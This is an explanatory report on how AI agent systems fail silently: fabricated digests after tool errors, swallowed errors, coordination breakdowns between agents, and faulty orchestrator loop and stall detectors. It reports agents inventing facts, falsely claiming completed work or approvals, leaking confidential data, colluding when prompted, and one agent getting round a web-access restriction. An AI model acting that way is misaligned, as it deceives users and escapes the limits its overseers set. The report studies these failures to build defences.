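| A. Environment quirks | 1 | The code is correct, but the live machine or messaging app behaves differently from the test machine | A text tool on the Mac stopped at an invalid character and disabled a monitoring script for seven days |
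| B. Wrong assumptions | 4 | The code and its tests share a false assumption | A program looked for a registry file in three wrong places, then ran without its filter for five days |
| C. Swallowed and diluted errors | 5 | A layer of software discards the error or strips out its cause | An exhausted quota appeared only as "502: Bad Gateway" |
| D. Fabrication | 4 | A model, or a fallback program, turns bad input into believable output | The user received an analysis of an invented crisis |
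| E. Omitted steps and blind diagnostics | 8 | Someone skips an operational step, or a diagnostic tool cannot see the fault | A finished job never ran because nobody added it to the schedule |

Wu owns the system and diagnosed it with Anthropic's Claude, which also helped build the system and write the postmortems and the paper. No independent annotator checked the classes. The study includes only silent failures that somebody eventually noticed, so its count of four fabrications can't be used to estimate how often agent systems fabricate. The study is more useful for its causal chains, which others can check against the public code and postmortems.

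### From a malformed character to a "platform crisis"

The invented crisis began in a nightly job that looks for common themes in about 290 notes. A first round of model calls extracts noteworthy points from the notes, and a final call combines them into a digest. The job went wrong in five steps:

1. Text copied from the web contained a malformed character. The program that was writing the model request as JSON stopped partway through.
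2. The incomplete request went to the adapter, the program that forwards requests to model providers. The adapter rejected it with HTTP error 400, the standard code for an invalid request.
3. A logging function printed the error on the same output channel as the results. The calling script saved everything on that channel, so its cache filled with lines reading "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
4. The final model call received these lines in place of the extracted points, along with its usual instruction to find themes. It wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". (Hugging Face is a site for sharing AI models.)
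5. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

Wu thinks the model wrote about this subject because trouble at a platform was the most likely story to fit a list of error codes. This explanation is a guess about the model, whereas the first three steps are ordinary software behaviour.

The repair that broke the chain was a change to one line. Command-line programs have two output channels, standard output for results and standard error for diagnostics. A script that captures a command's output normally receives only the first. In simplified form, the change looks like this:

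```
log() { echo "$1"; }         # before: the message joins the results
log() { echo "$1" >&2; }     # after: the message goes to standard error

points=$(extract_points)     # saves standard output only
```

Wu also cleaned up malformed characters, changed how the program handles encoding errors and added warnings to the prompt, but credits the `>&2` redirect with stopping the chain of errors. The redirect does not recover the missing points, so the job still has to check whether its first stage returned nothing. Otherwise, the final model will write a digest from an empty list.

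### Alerts, unlabelled facts and a reserved file

In a second incident, the system saved a monitoring alert to the chat history as if it were one of the assistant's normal replies. The user asked a question about software architecture 36 minutes later, which had nothing to do with the alert. The model replied that it had received a follow-up task from the alert, and told the user to give the Mac's job scheduler full disk access. Neither the question nor the alert supported these instructions. Weeks later, Wu found that missing disk access was causing a different fault, so the invented advice was partly relevant by coincidence. An investigator who checked only whether the advice was sensible might have missed that the model had made it up.

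Accurate material can have the same effect if its source isn't labeled. An evening digest job gave its model a list of the day's research papers relevant to the user's project. The model inferred that the project "must have shipped" and announced a community release. It cited an internal version number that appears only in the project's change log and invented a source tag for the announcement.

One of the four fabrications came from a fallback program rather than a model. When the model call in a weekly review job failed, the program sent out leftover headings as if they were the review and recorded in a status file that a model had written the text. The output looked normal enough that nobody questioned it for weeks.

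In another case, an agent's own misplaced notes caused silence instead of a false report. After dealing with an alert, the agent wrote "task complete" notes in HEARTBEAT.md, which is a reserved filename. According to OpenClaw's *HEARTBEAT.md template*, an empty file turns off periodic "heartbeat" calls to the model, and any task in the file turns them on. The notes activated instructions telling the model to reply with a fixed acknowledgement if nothing needed attention. The gateway, which delivers messages, removes that acknowledgement before sending. For 13 hours the model answered every message from the user with the acknowledgement, so the user received nothing. Wu's system now intercepts any attempt by the model to write to the file.

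### How an error loses its cause

Some errors do reach a person, but without the information needed to fix them. For two days the evening digest failed with "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway", a generic code for trouble with another server. The main model provider had been failing, so the system had switched to a backup provider, and the daytime jobs had used up the backup's free quota. The backup provider's reply explained this. The explanation disappeared as the error moved through the system:

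| Layer | What it passed on |
|---|---|
| Backup provider | An error reply that included the cause |
| Adapter | A 502 error with the provider's reply inside it |
| Proxy | The short error text only, because it never read the reply inside |
| Digest job | "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |

Wu calls this dilution. Each layer handled the error reasonably, but the final alert didn't show that the fix was more quota or fewer daytime requests.

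Swallowing occurs when a layer discards an error altogether. Wu's daily audit counted only checks with the status "fail". A check that crashed had the status "error", so the audit did not count it and reported that every rule held. In a related case, the audit looked for the code of 67 checks in the wrong field, so for months it ran 67 empty programs, all of which passed.

An empty result can also mean that access was denied. For 60 days, a backup to an external disk failed because macOS denies scheduled jobs access to such disks by default. The diagnostic tools ran under the same restriction and returned nothing, which the system recorded as a normal result. In the refund service, if a tool that looks up earlier refunds returned an empty list whenever it lacked permission, an agent would conclude that the customer had never had a refund and could issue a second one.

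*How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, a November 2026 IBM report by Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, describes similar faults in a different kind of system, a memory the researchers built to let agents learn from their own past runs. Three operational failures took up more of their calendar time than any research question, though they do not say how much. In one, a model rejected a setting with an HTTP 400 error and the harness suppressed the error. Every task failed after exactly one model call, but the run still finished with a plausible-looking log. The other two were truncated output from an overlong model call and network connections that dropped during evaluations lasting several hours.

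In CUGA, IBM's multi-agent assistant, the same team also had a memory that never stored anything new because one code path never called the function that saves memories. An evaluation on 50 tasks found no significant benefit from the memory, and the team only later discovered that the bug had been present throughout. After the repair, memory raised task completion from 87.8% to 93.2% with GLM-5.3-Flash, while the gains with GPT-4.1 were within the noise. The first evaluation did not test the memory, though it might have found no benefit even without the bug.

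### How readily models fill the gap

To measure how often models turn a fault into a false report, researchers in two experiments gave them faulty tool results on purpose.

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a set of 688 questions about fictional company records, such as an account balance. The model had to call a tool to find each answer, but the tool never returned a usable one. With a prompt typical of deployed systems, 14.1% of the responses were dishonest, meaning the model either stated a value or cited an invented policy as the reason for not giving one.

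The rate of dishonest responses depended almost entirely on whether the tool's status showed the failure. It was zero when the tool returned "error". When the tool returned "ok" with unusable content, the rate ranged from 3.5% for text cut off before the value to 45.3% for a redacted value. These figures include responses that repeated the placeholder or corrupted text as if it were the answer, which a person would often notice.

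In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) ran four agents 2,100 times on longer tasks with real files and databases, with a fault planted in each run. The agents fabricated an answer in 17.3% of runs, and the type of fault explained more of the variation than the model did. They fabricated in 38.3% of runs where the tool could return partial data, compared with 15.3% where the system denied permission. In one run, the tool returned only half the rows, and the agent reported $32,000 as the total revenue for all of them. The correct total was $48,750.

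Kaynar and colleagues tested whether the content of a tool's response mattered by changing only what the tool returned and keeping the task and the point of failure the same. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, and in 16.0% when it returned an explicit denial. In 91% of the runs with partial or malformed data, the agents repeated the faulty call at most once.

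Incomplete data was the least harmful unmarked fault in Sethi and colleagues' study but the most harmful in Kaynar and colleagues', probably because the two studies asked different kinds of questions. Sethi and colleagues asked for a single value, and cutting the data removed it, so the agent could see that it was missing. Kaynar and colleagues often asked for totals, which an agent can calculate even when rows are missing. Neither experiment reproduces Wu's case, in which the model received a recognisable error message through the channel for data.

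### Keeping errors out of the model's input

Wu's first defence is to keep diagnostics and data in separate channels everywhere, not just in the job that failed. A scanner now searches the whole code base for log messages that go to standard output. Wu has published it as part of *openclaw-ontology-engine*, a package that also looks for code that silently discards errors. Programs that produce alerts now tag them, and the proxy removes tagged alerts from the chat history before the model reads it.

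Jayaram and colleagues recommend checks that do not depend on anyone reading a log. The harness should stop at any error within a task, confirm that each task made a minimum number of model calls, and confirm that the memory store is growing. The model-call check would have caught their swallowed 400 error, and the memory-store check would have caught the missing memory writes.

Errors also need to keep their original cause as they move between layers. This almost always helps the person repairing the system, but its effect on an agent is less predictable. In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested error messages on five OpenAI models that could act only by calling tools. When a login had expired, the agents recovered in 61% of runs after the message "Operation failed" and in 82% after a message that stated the cause. After a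 rate limit, stating the cause cut recovery from 59% to 5%, because the agents stopped instead of trying again. A message that also named the call to repeat raised recovery to 88%. Repeated calls succeeded immediately in this test, which a real rate limit might not allow.

### Source labels

Credibility labels address the problem behind the false release announcement. Wu's system gives each source one of five credibility levels when it adds that source's text to a prompt. Wu does not report the labels' effect separately, but Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) measured a similar method in *LaunderBench*. They wrote 100 sets of web pages in which several pages repeated a claim from one weak source, such as an anonymous guess.

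When asked directly, GPT-4o recognised the weak sourcing in 97 of the 100 sets. But when it wrote a summary and then answered from the summary alone, it presented the claim as established in 76 sets. Attaching GPT-4o's own label to the summary reduced this to 3. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made no such mistakes when they answered from the pages.

The method moves the risk of error to whoever assigns the label. Jiao and colleagues also had a deliberately weak model assign the labels, and four models answered from them. Those four models presented the weak claim as established in 159 of 164 cases with a wrong label and in none of 236 with a correct one. Software can also lose labels. An early version of IBM's memory system dropped the record of how many past lessons supported each piece of advice. Even with the count intact, one piece of advice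 with a high count was wrong and made an agent stop reading a list after the first page.

### Prompt rules as the last layer

Wu treats instructions to the model as the last layer of defence. All nine jobs that call a model share a set of rules, which range from a general ban on inventing facts to specific phrases taken from past incidents. The rules also require the model to tag claims that connect different fields as strongly or weakly supported. After Wu introduced these measures, the targeted patterns, such as long causal chains and claims beginning with "therefore", fell by 53% to 92% in one job. This before-and-after count measures styles of argument that often accompany fabrication, not how many statements were false.

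Controlled tests suggest that a prompt rule works when the model can see that something is wrong. Sethi and colleagues found that none of the standard prompts in nine agent frameworks included instructions for handling a tool failure. When they added a short instruction to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before each answer, dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. Software can also read the status line, so the harness can stop a failed result from being passed on. Every tool result in the test was unusable, so the test does not show whether the instruction also makes a model reject good data.

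Kaynar and colleagues told their agents to report missing data and never invent values. The fabrication rate fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but with partial data it went from 38% to 40%. An agent that hasn't noticed the missing rows has no reason to apply the rule.

A second program that checks the answer has the same weakness. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that compared the values in each answer with the tool results, and fabrication fell to 10.8%. With partial data, it fell only to 32.1%. The monitor ran only after a visible error, and a total calculated from half the rows matches those rows. Using another model to judge whether the agent succeeded is no more reliable. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested five models as judges of customer-service agents that had claimed success. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, no judge scored above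 0.65 at separating false claims from true ones, partly because the judges gave credit for a confident closing message.

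## How agents working together act on conflicting assumptions

Agents can mislead each other even when every tool works. Agents working in parallel have separate contexts and exchange information only through messages and shared files. If the refund service's orchestrator started two payment agents on order 48213 at the same time, neither would have information about the other, and the customer could receive $40 twice.

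Three 2026 studies recorded thousands of runs in which agents wrote software, negotiated or debated together. All three are experiments, so they can show how coordination failures happen but not how often in production.

### Five recurring breakdowns

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had pairs of coding agents add different features to the same program. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied agents that work for different people or organisations. Traces from the two studies contain clear examples of five kinds of breakdown.

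Agents duplicate or overwrite each other's work. In one coding run, an agent warned its partner not to add the same identifier type to both branches of the code, because the branches would then conflict. The partner added it anyway and left out the curly braces that the format required. The merged program kept the faulty version and failed its tests. In another run, one agent rewrote a class in the region where its partner had added two functions, and the merge dropped both functions without reporting a conflict.

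Agents also break commitments to each other. One agent said it would add two parameters to a function and later reported that it had added both, but only one was in the merged code. Its partner was working on a separate branch and could not see the code, so it had to rely on the message.

Agents sometimes leave each other's questions unanswered. In one case, an agent asked its partner, "Which approach would you prefer?" and never received a reply, and both continued working with different assumptions about the design.

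A lead agent may file the team's work before all the other agents have replied. In one legal task, a lead asked a financial analyst and a technical specialist to help compare market shares, then filed the memorandum once the analyst had answered. The specialist, which held the expert report, had also been waiting for the analyst. When it tried to send its assessment, the channel to the lead had closed. The memorandum still scored 0.95 out of 1.

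Agents accept a colleague's claim without checking it. In a task that required the winner of the 2026 football World Cup, the only agent with web access told the agent filing the answer that it could not get online. Its page-fetching tool had failed twice, but it never tried the command line, which worked for another agent in the same role. The run scored 0. In another run, a lead agent accepted quotations from its colleagues and noted "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the pages. The answer was correct, so nobody could tell from the score that the lead had skipped the check.

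### CooperBench: two agents on one code base

CooperBench contains 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. In each task, two agents are given one feature each. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines. The two features affect overlapping code but are compatible, and human developers wrote a combined solution that passes all the tests. In 77.3% of tasks, the reference solutions for the two features conflict when merged without adjustment.

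Each agent sees only its own feature and works in its own container for up to 100 actions. It can message its partner at any time, and the harness adds the message to the partner's next prompt. An evaluation program then merges the two sets of changes, using a small model to resolve trivial conflicts. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent implements both features.

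| Model | Solved by one agent | Solved by a pair | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 | 183 | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 | 168 | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 | 91 | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 | 87 | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 | 30 | 27% |

Pairs solved 46% fewer tasks than single agents across the five models. The paper's abstract puts the drop at 30%, but it was larger for every model except the weakest. On 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

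Dividing the work does not have to lower success rates this much. In the version Khatua and colleagues presented at a conference in October 2026, pairs of human developers solved nine in ten tasks under the same constraints, compared with three in ten for agents. The best models also failed about half the time on tasks where each agent could implement its own feature alone.

Messages between the agents reduced merge conflicts but did not raise the success rate. GPT-5 pairs succeeded in 27.9% of tasks with or without messaging, although the agents spent up to a fifth of their steps communicating. Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs where an agent sent a plan in the first turn and in 51.5% of other runs, though the plans may not have caused the difference.

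Khatua and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing agreement on where to edit from agreement on what to build. In one run, two agents were extending a function that groups items in a list. They exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers. One agent's new option had to be off by default, but the other agent reported it as on by default, and neither noticed.

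The researchers used GPT-5 to sort failed runs into ten symptoms, and its labels matched those of human experts in 48 of 50 runs. Besides overlapping work, broken commitments and unanswered questions, the symptoms include incompatible designs, claims that the partner cannot verify, and repetitive status messages, which accounted for 14.7%.

They also read 50 failed traces to identify the underlying gaps:

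- In 42%, an agent had received its partner's plan but acted as though the partner's work did not exist (expectation).
- In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised (commitment).
- In 26%, the agents failed to exchange the information they needed (communication).

In the largest group of failures, the agent that needed the information had received it, so more reliable message delivery would not have prevented them. However, the sample is small, and assigning a single cause to a conversation takes a good deal of judgement.

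### Newer results on CooperBench

The gap was much smaller with a newer model, GPT-5.5, in runs that CooperBench (2026) published in May 2026. Paired agents in those runs could also exchange code through Git, a version-control system.

| Arrangement | Tasks passed | Share | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two peers with shared Git | 329 of 645 | 51% | 3 min 26 s |
| One agent | 362 of 652 | 56% | 3 min 50 s |
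| Lead and member, with shared task list and notes | 390 of 636 | 61% | 4 min 23 s |
| The same team without its written protocol | 403 of 651 | 62% | 4 min 6 s |

The success rate of pairs was about 8% below that of a single agent, while the gap for GPT-5 was 42%. If the tasks were independent, an 8% gap would arise by chance about one time in ten. Many tasks share features, so the real uncertainty is greater.

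The newer runs used a different model and a different harness, and they gave the agents access to each other's code. In a trial on 50 tasks, single agents did about equally well with two harnesses (27 and 28 successes), but pairs of agents passed 25 of 50 tasks with one harness and 20 of 48 with the other.

Git access also led some agents to copy so much from each other that both ended up with the same feature and the other feature was lost. In 72% of the pairs' failures, the tests could not run, usually because the combined code would not load. The remaining problem was therefore mostly in combining the work rather than writing each part.

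*Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excluded 183 of the benchmark's 652 tasks as broken before testing its own system. If nobody can solve those tasks, all the success rates above are too low, for both single agents and pairs.

### Agents that act for different parties

In CooperBench, both agents share the goal of producing a working program. Shekkizhar and colleagues studied agents that each represent a different person or organisation, called a principal. For instance, a buyer's agent and a seller's agent may need to agree without revealing the prices they would accept.

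The analysis covered more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, which ranged from cooperative work, such as legal drafting, to security investigations and price negotiations. Each agent ran in its own container with private documents, tools and credentials. Agents could find each other in a directory and exchange messages through a central hub. They ran in Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, with recent models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

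The researchers compared what the agents said with logs of what the agents did, and derived 20 failure modes. Seven of them have no counterpart in MAST.

| Group | Modes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery and delegation | 5 | Never contacting an agent that holds needed material; changing a price limit when passing on a task |
| Grounding and consistency | 5 | Filing before a reply arrives; reporting a document as missing when a colleague has it |
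| Verification | 4 | Relying on an unchecked claim; noticing a contradiction and doing nothing about it |
| Conduct and fidelity | 6 | Claiming an approval that never happened; revealing private information; colluding |

Lead agents contacted their peers mainly when the wording of the task named what those peers held. A listing in the directory was often not enough. In one task, a lead reported that the excerpts from a zoning law "were not furnished", although the only other agent in the system had them. In 46 runs, a lead running in Codex sent no messages and never mentioned the listed agents. Some leads explained why they stayed silent. One decided that it should not send privileged legal work to agents that had not asked for it, which would have been sensible if those agents had been outsiders.

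Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent fetched a document or queried a source again to check a peer's factual claim, though agents sometimes repeated a calculation. Automated tools did most of the labelling, so the researchers may have missed a rare exception. In many scenarios, only the peer had the evidence, so an agent could check the claim only by asking the peer again.

Checks took place when the system required them. In one scenario, a trainer had to hand a finished model to a release agent. The first version failed a mandatory numerical comparison, and the release went ahead only after later versions matched exactly.

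Even an agent that detected a contradiction often failed to act on it. A shopping agent was trying to buy eight tents, and the merchant's agent said that most would have to wait 18 days for a factory delivery. The shopping agent pointed out that a public warehouse record showed the tents shipping earlier. The merchant had 40 tents in stock, but its agent would not disclose the number. The shopping agent then gave up and recorded that no purchase was possible.

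Overall scores did not reflect many of these failures. In one dispute over a service outage, the two agents filed matching agreements for a $24,000 credit and passed all ten checks, although the vendor's agent had revealed confidential findings about the cause of an incident. In contract negotiations, 73 of 175 valid agreements matched on both sides but left out terms that would have increased the parties' combined gain. On the legal tasks, replacing the lead agent changed the score, while replacing the specialists had little consistent effect. The scoring rewarded the lead's final document, so a lead could score well without consulting anyone.

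These results show that the failures occur, but they do not give reliable rates. Each family of models ran mainly in its own harness, so the effect of the model cannot be separated from the effect of the harness. Some scenarios also instructed an agent to conceal evidence or encouraged buyers to collude, and no model colluded without that encouragement.

### Debates that settle on a wrong answer

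In a debate, several agents answer the same question and revise their answers after reading each other's. For *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran debates on 7,300 tasks in medicine, finance, ethics, programming and other subjects. They analysed the 3,211 runs that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer.

Most debates had three, five or seven agents and lasted up to five rounds. In the standard form, a moderator stayed out of the discussion and chose an answer at the end if the agents still disagreed. In the hierarchical form, a supervisor asked questions, gave guidance and made the final decision when necessary. In other versions, the agents had tools or assigned roles such as sceptic and verifier. In the coding tasks, agents wrote and reviewed a program over several rounds.

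GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-4.1-mini did most of the labelling. A failed debate could have several labels, so the rows below the first overlap.

| Label | Failed debates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Moderator or hierarchy failure | 1,379 | 42.9% |
| Unstable coordination (the group drifts or keeps switching answers) | 856 | 26.7% |
| Weak oversight between rounds | 348 | 10.8% |
| Faulty final selection or combination of answers | 219 | 6.8% |

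The label in the first row includes the other three, and its name is misleading because most of its cases involve a group that could not agree on an answer. This can happen when the moderator has no power to intervene. The 219 cases in the last row are the clearest examples of a bad final decision.

The most common problems overall were keeping a wrong interpretation after someone offered a correction (62.1%) and agreeing too early (59.6%). In 1,053 debates, agents treated agreement as evidence, much like the leads that accepted a colleague's claim. Pitre and colleagues also labelled 500 successful debates and found moderator or hierarchy failures in 12.0% of them, compared with 42.5% of failed debates on the same datasets. The true difference is probably smaller, because the annotation prompt for the failed debates included a statement that something had gone wrong.

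Comparisons on the same questions are better evidence about design. Adding a supervisor reduced switching between answers but not the overall failure rate. Increasing the group from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures either, and the share of debates in which the group overrode a correct minority rose from 11.4% to 17.7%. Letting agents retrieve evidence helped far more, reducing failures from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that required combining several facts.

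The agents ran on open-weight models, some of them small, and did not divide up a project or edit shared files. The results are therefore most relevant to systems that use several models to reach one answer.

### Reports from deployed systems

Du and colleagues cite a report from real use by the AI company Prime Intellect, in which GPT-5.6 Sol noticed unexpected changes to shared code, suspected interference from subagents, and gave its research advisors read-only instructions. This resembles the overwritten work in CooperBench, although the model's suspicion is not proof that subagents made the changes.

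Agents can also end up with conflicting information because of inconsistent state, which Rehman and colleagues found in issue trackers. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a false report of an undone change, which resembles a broken promise between agents but misled a person.

Agents in use also look for ways around restrictions, a behavior Shekkizhar and colleagues call environment probing. In one of their runs, an agent without web access got the answer through its model provider's search service. The closest parallel to this behavior is the group of access-control incidents in Al Hasan and Biswas's study.

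These reports contain no clear cases of agents leaving each other's questions unanswered, filing early or colluding. Public issues rarely include the messages agents exchanged, so such failures could be common even if they don't appear there.

### The case for more structure

Researchers and companies disagree about the remedy. One proposal is to replace free conversation with fixed procedures. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) treats the problem as scheduling. Before any agent starts, a planner assigns separate parts of the code to agents that will run at the same time. It also orders the merges so that interface changes go in before the code that relies on them. This works only if the planner correctly predicts which files each task will affect and the agents stay within their parts.

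Some kinds of structure appeared to help in the GPT-5.5 runs. The team with a lead passed 61% of tasks, against 56% for a single agent, largely because the lead combined both features into one program. In a 50-task trial, removing the shared notes reduced the team's successes from 31 of 50 to 15 of 46, and removing the task list reduced them to 20 of 48. Removing the written protocol did not reduce successes. According to CooperBench, the protocol had the lead spend time pressing its partner to mark items as done.

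Du and colleagues tested Relic, a system in which agents propose rules, such as requiring a review for every interface change, after problems recur. Once the team adopts a rule, software enforces it by assigning the reviewer, and can block work that lacks the required evidence. In 360 runs with three models, teams using this process completed 19.8% of the required groups of tests, compared with 14.1% for otherwise identical teams without it. When new agents took over, they passed 25.4% of behavioural tests with no inherited rules, 34.6% with the rules as text, and 41.2% with the rules enforced.

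The main objection is that many reported gains are too small to trust. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) compared two arrangements that should have performed equally on customer-service tasks. They differed by 10 percentage points in one set of runs and by 0 in another. The gains reported for seven of ten recent coordination designs are too small to distinguish from this kind of noise. The experiment had few informative cases and does not show that coordination methods fail. CooperBench's team result covers more than 600 tasks, but the team's 6-point advantage comes from one set of runs and still needs to be repeated. The team was also the slowest arrangement, because the lead kept working for about two minutes after its partner had finished.

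### The case for fewer agents

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued in its 2025 post *Don't Build Multi-Agents* that most work should stay with one agent in one continuous context. Every action involves decisions that agents leave out of their messages, such as a choice of visual style. Agents that cannot see each other's full history will therefore make conflicting choices.

*The Specification Gap* (2026) compared splitting programming tasks between agents with giving them to a single agent. Splitting reduced success by an average of 31.5 percentage points with Claude Sonnet and 32.3 with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The reduction occurred at every level of detail in the specification. CooperBench's original results are consistent with this, particularly the decline from two agents to four.

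Anthropic reached a different conclusion for research tasks in its 2025 post *How we built our multi-agent research system*. A lead agent with several subagents outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on an internal evaluation, though such systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. The subagents could search for different things without affecting each other's work. Anthropic considered most coding tasks less suitable because fewer of their parts can be done in parallel, so the two companies disagree less than the title of Cognition's post suggests.

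Teams of agents can also outperform a single agent on software. In Du and colleagues' longer projects, one agent completed 8.2% of the groups of tests, less than half the share that Relic's teams completed. The single agent also used fewer than half as many tokens, so some of the teams' advantage may come from doing more work. A single agent on a long project also has to compact its context more often, with the losses described earlier.

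### The case for better models

*AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports that CooperBench's developers recommend training models in a way that rewards coordination. They say better prompting will not solve the problem, and their own attempts to improve the prompt brought only marginal gains.

The best evidence for this view is the narrowing of the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, though the change of harness may explain part of it. Models also responded differently when Shekkizhar and colleagues encouraged buyers to collude. Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet refused, while the agents in Codex and Cursor took part.

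*The Specification Gap* presents the similar losses for Sonnet and Haiku as evidence that the problem does not depend on model capability. But the two models did almost equally well as single agents on these tasks, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a much stronger model would do. Shekkizhar and colleagues' study provides stronger evidence for the claim, because its agents used some of the strongest models of 2026 and still did not check their peers' factual claims.

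The choice of remedy also depends on who controls the agents. A company can give a task to one agent or make all its agents follow the same procedure, but a buyer and a seller cannot put their private documents into one context or retrain each other's models. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, point out that once agents cross organisational boundaries, no one organisation can put the necessary controls in place. The parties then have to agree on checks that the shared system carries out, such as comparing both sides' records before an agreement takes effect.

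## How orchestrators misjudge and misdirect their agents

The orchestrator, the software that supervises agents, can also cause failures when it acts on poor evidence. It may leave a useless loop running, stop an agent that has nearly finished, send a repair to the wrong agent or reject correct work.

The most detailed account is Shaikh and colleagues' August 2026 study of their software-building platform, which splits each product into components and assigns agents to build and repair them. The team's log contains 147 numbered incidents over 81 identified runs. The people who built the platform also diagnosed the incidents, often by undoing a repair and reproducing the failure. The log over-represents failures that seemed worth writing down, so it cannot be used to estimate how common each kind is.

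### Three assumptions from web services

Orchestrators tend to borrow their safety mechanisms from web services. A program that calls a web service sets a timeout, the longest it will wait for a reply, and may retry the call if no reply comes. A circuit breaker stops all calls to a service once errors pass a threshold. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, explains how Amazon's engineers choose a timeout. They decide what rate of false timeouts they can accept, such as 0.1% of requests, and set the timeout at the response time that 99.9% of requests stay within.

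Shaikh and colleagues argue that these mechanisms rest on three assumptions, and that agents break all of them. One is that a request can be safely repeated. Even for ordinary web services, Amazon considers a call with side effects unsafe to retry unless it is idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect. Engineers can make a fixed list of operations idempotent, but an agent chooses its operations during the run and may choose different ones on a second attempt.

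Orchestrators can also mistake a slow agent for a failed one. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured ten agent applications and examined production records, including 178,799 sessions from a single day. Tasks that used the same system component differed in duration by up to 32 times, so a timeout that suits one task may be far too short for another. Production sessions often sat idle for minutes or hours between steps while still holding the conversation, files and tool state they needed to continue. An orchestrator that shut down such a session because it seemed to have failed would destroy that state.

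An abandoned agent has already used paid model time and may have left records in a database, so the remaining assumption, that discarding a request has no consequences, is wrong. Retries at several levels multiply both the expense and the load. In Amazon's example, a call passes through five layers of services and each layer tries three times, which puts 3⁵ = 243 times the normal load on the database at the bottom. Retries multiply in the same way, on a smaller scale, when an orchestrator retries an agent whose harness also retries its tool calls.

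### Loops of successful calls

A circuit breaker would not have stopped the verifying agent described in the first section, because all 54 of its identical calls succeeded. The agent made about one call every twelve seconds, so the replies came quickly and a timeout on each call would not have helped either.

Some harnesses look for repetition instead. The one Fan and colleagues used for their experiments counts consecutive calls to the same tool with byte-identical arguments. It inserts a reminder into the model's context after five such calls, and ends the run after eight if all eight failed in the same way. Under these rules, the verifying agent would have received a reminder and could then have continued indefinitely. Ending the run after any eight identical calls would have stopped it, but would also stop an agent that was checking every minute whether a long build had finished.

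A limit on the total number of steps is the usual backstop, and most agent frameworks provide one. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that developers sometimes omit the limit, set it too loosely or put it outside the loop it should control. In Bisheng, an open-source project, the code for one model provider kept calling the model for as long as its output requested a tool, with no limit on passes or time. Each pass added the request and the result to the conversation, which made the next call longer and more expensive.

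Hou and colleagues wrote a program that searches source code for such loops and ran it on 6,549 agent projects. It flagged 74 cases, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. That is fewer than one project in a hundred, but nobody knows how many loops the program missed, and it can't detect agents that make no progress for reasons not visible in the code. The 68 cases are defects that could produce an endless loop, and most may never have done so in use.

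### Stall detectors that stop improving work

An orchestrator can measure progress instead of counting errors. After each round of an agent's repair of a component, Shaikh and colleagues' platform computed a fingerprint, a short identifier for the current state of the failure. If the fingerprint stayed the same for three rounds, the platform treated the repair as stalled and stopped it.

The platform derived the fingerprint from the name of the failing check. That name stays the same whether the agent has fixed four defects or none. The hypothetical example below shows the effect on a repair that is going well.

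| Repair round | Defects left | Fingerprint | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | refund_test | Continue |
| 2 | 3 | refund_test | Continue |
| 3 | 1 | refund_test | Stop: no progress |

Every repair that relied on a model always ended in the third round unless it had already succeeded. In one run, the number of finished components fell from six out of six to three. A rule meant to give extra attempts to improving repairs used the same fingerprint, so it could not detect improvement either.

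The team changed both rules to ignore evidence made up entirely of identifiers that repeat by design. When it replayed two old repairs, the improving one now continued past the third round, and the stuck one still stopped. Shaikh and colleagues later trace one run of nearly five hours. The detector reported a stall 23 times without ending a component that was still improving. The run had 12 terminal component failures but eventually passed all 21 required checks.

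Public reports describe false alarms in other agents. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, uses a second model to check whether the first is stuck. *fix(core): reduce LLM-based loop detection false positives* (SandyTao520, 2026) explains that the checker was flagging legitimate batch work, such as adding a header to many files. The checker received only the recent turns, not the original request, which would have shown that the user wanted the repetition. Its instructions also didn't specify that calls to the same tool on different files are different actions.

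The change, which Google merged in March 2026, added the user's request to the detector's context and had it compare the arguments of each call. It also moved the first check from turn 30 to turn 40 and lengthened the normal gap between checks from 3 turns to 10. Checking later reduces false alarms but lets a real loop run longer. The developers did not publish false-alarm rates from before and after the change.

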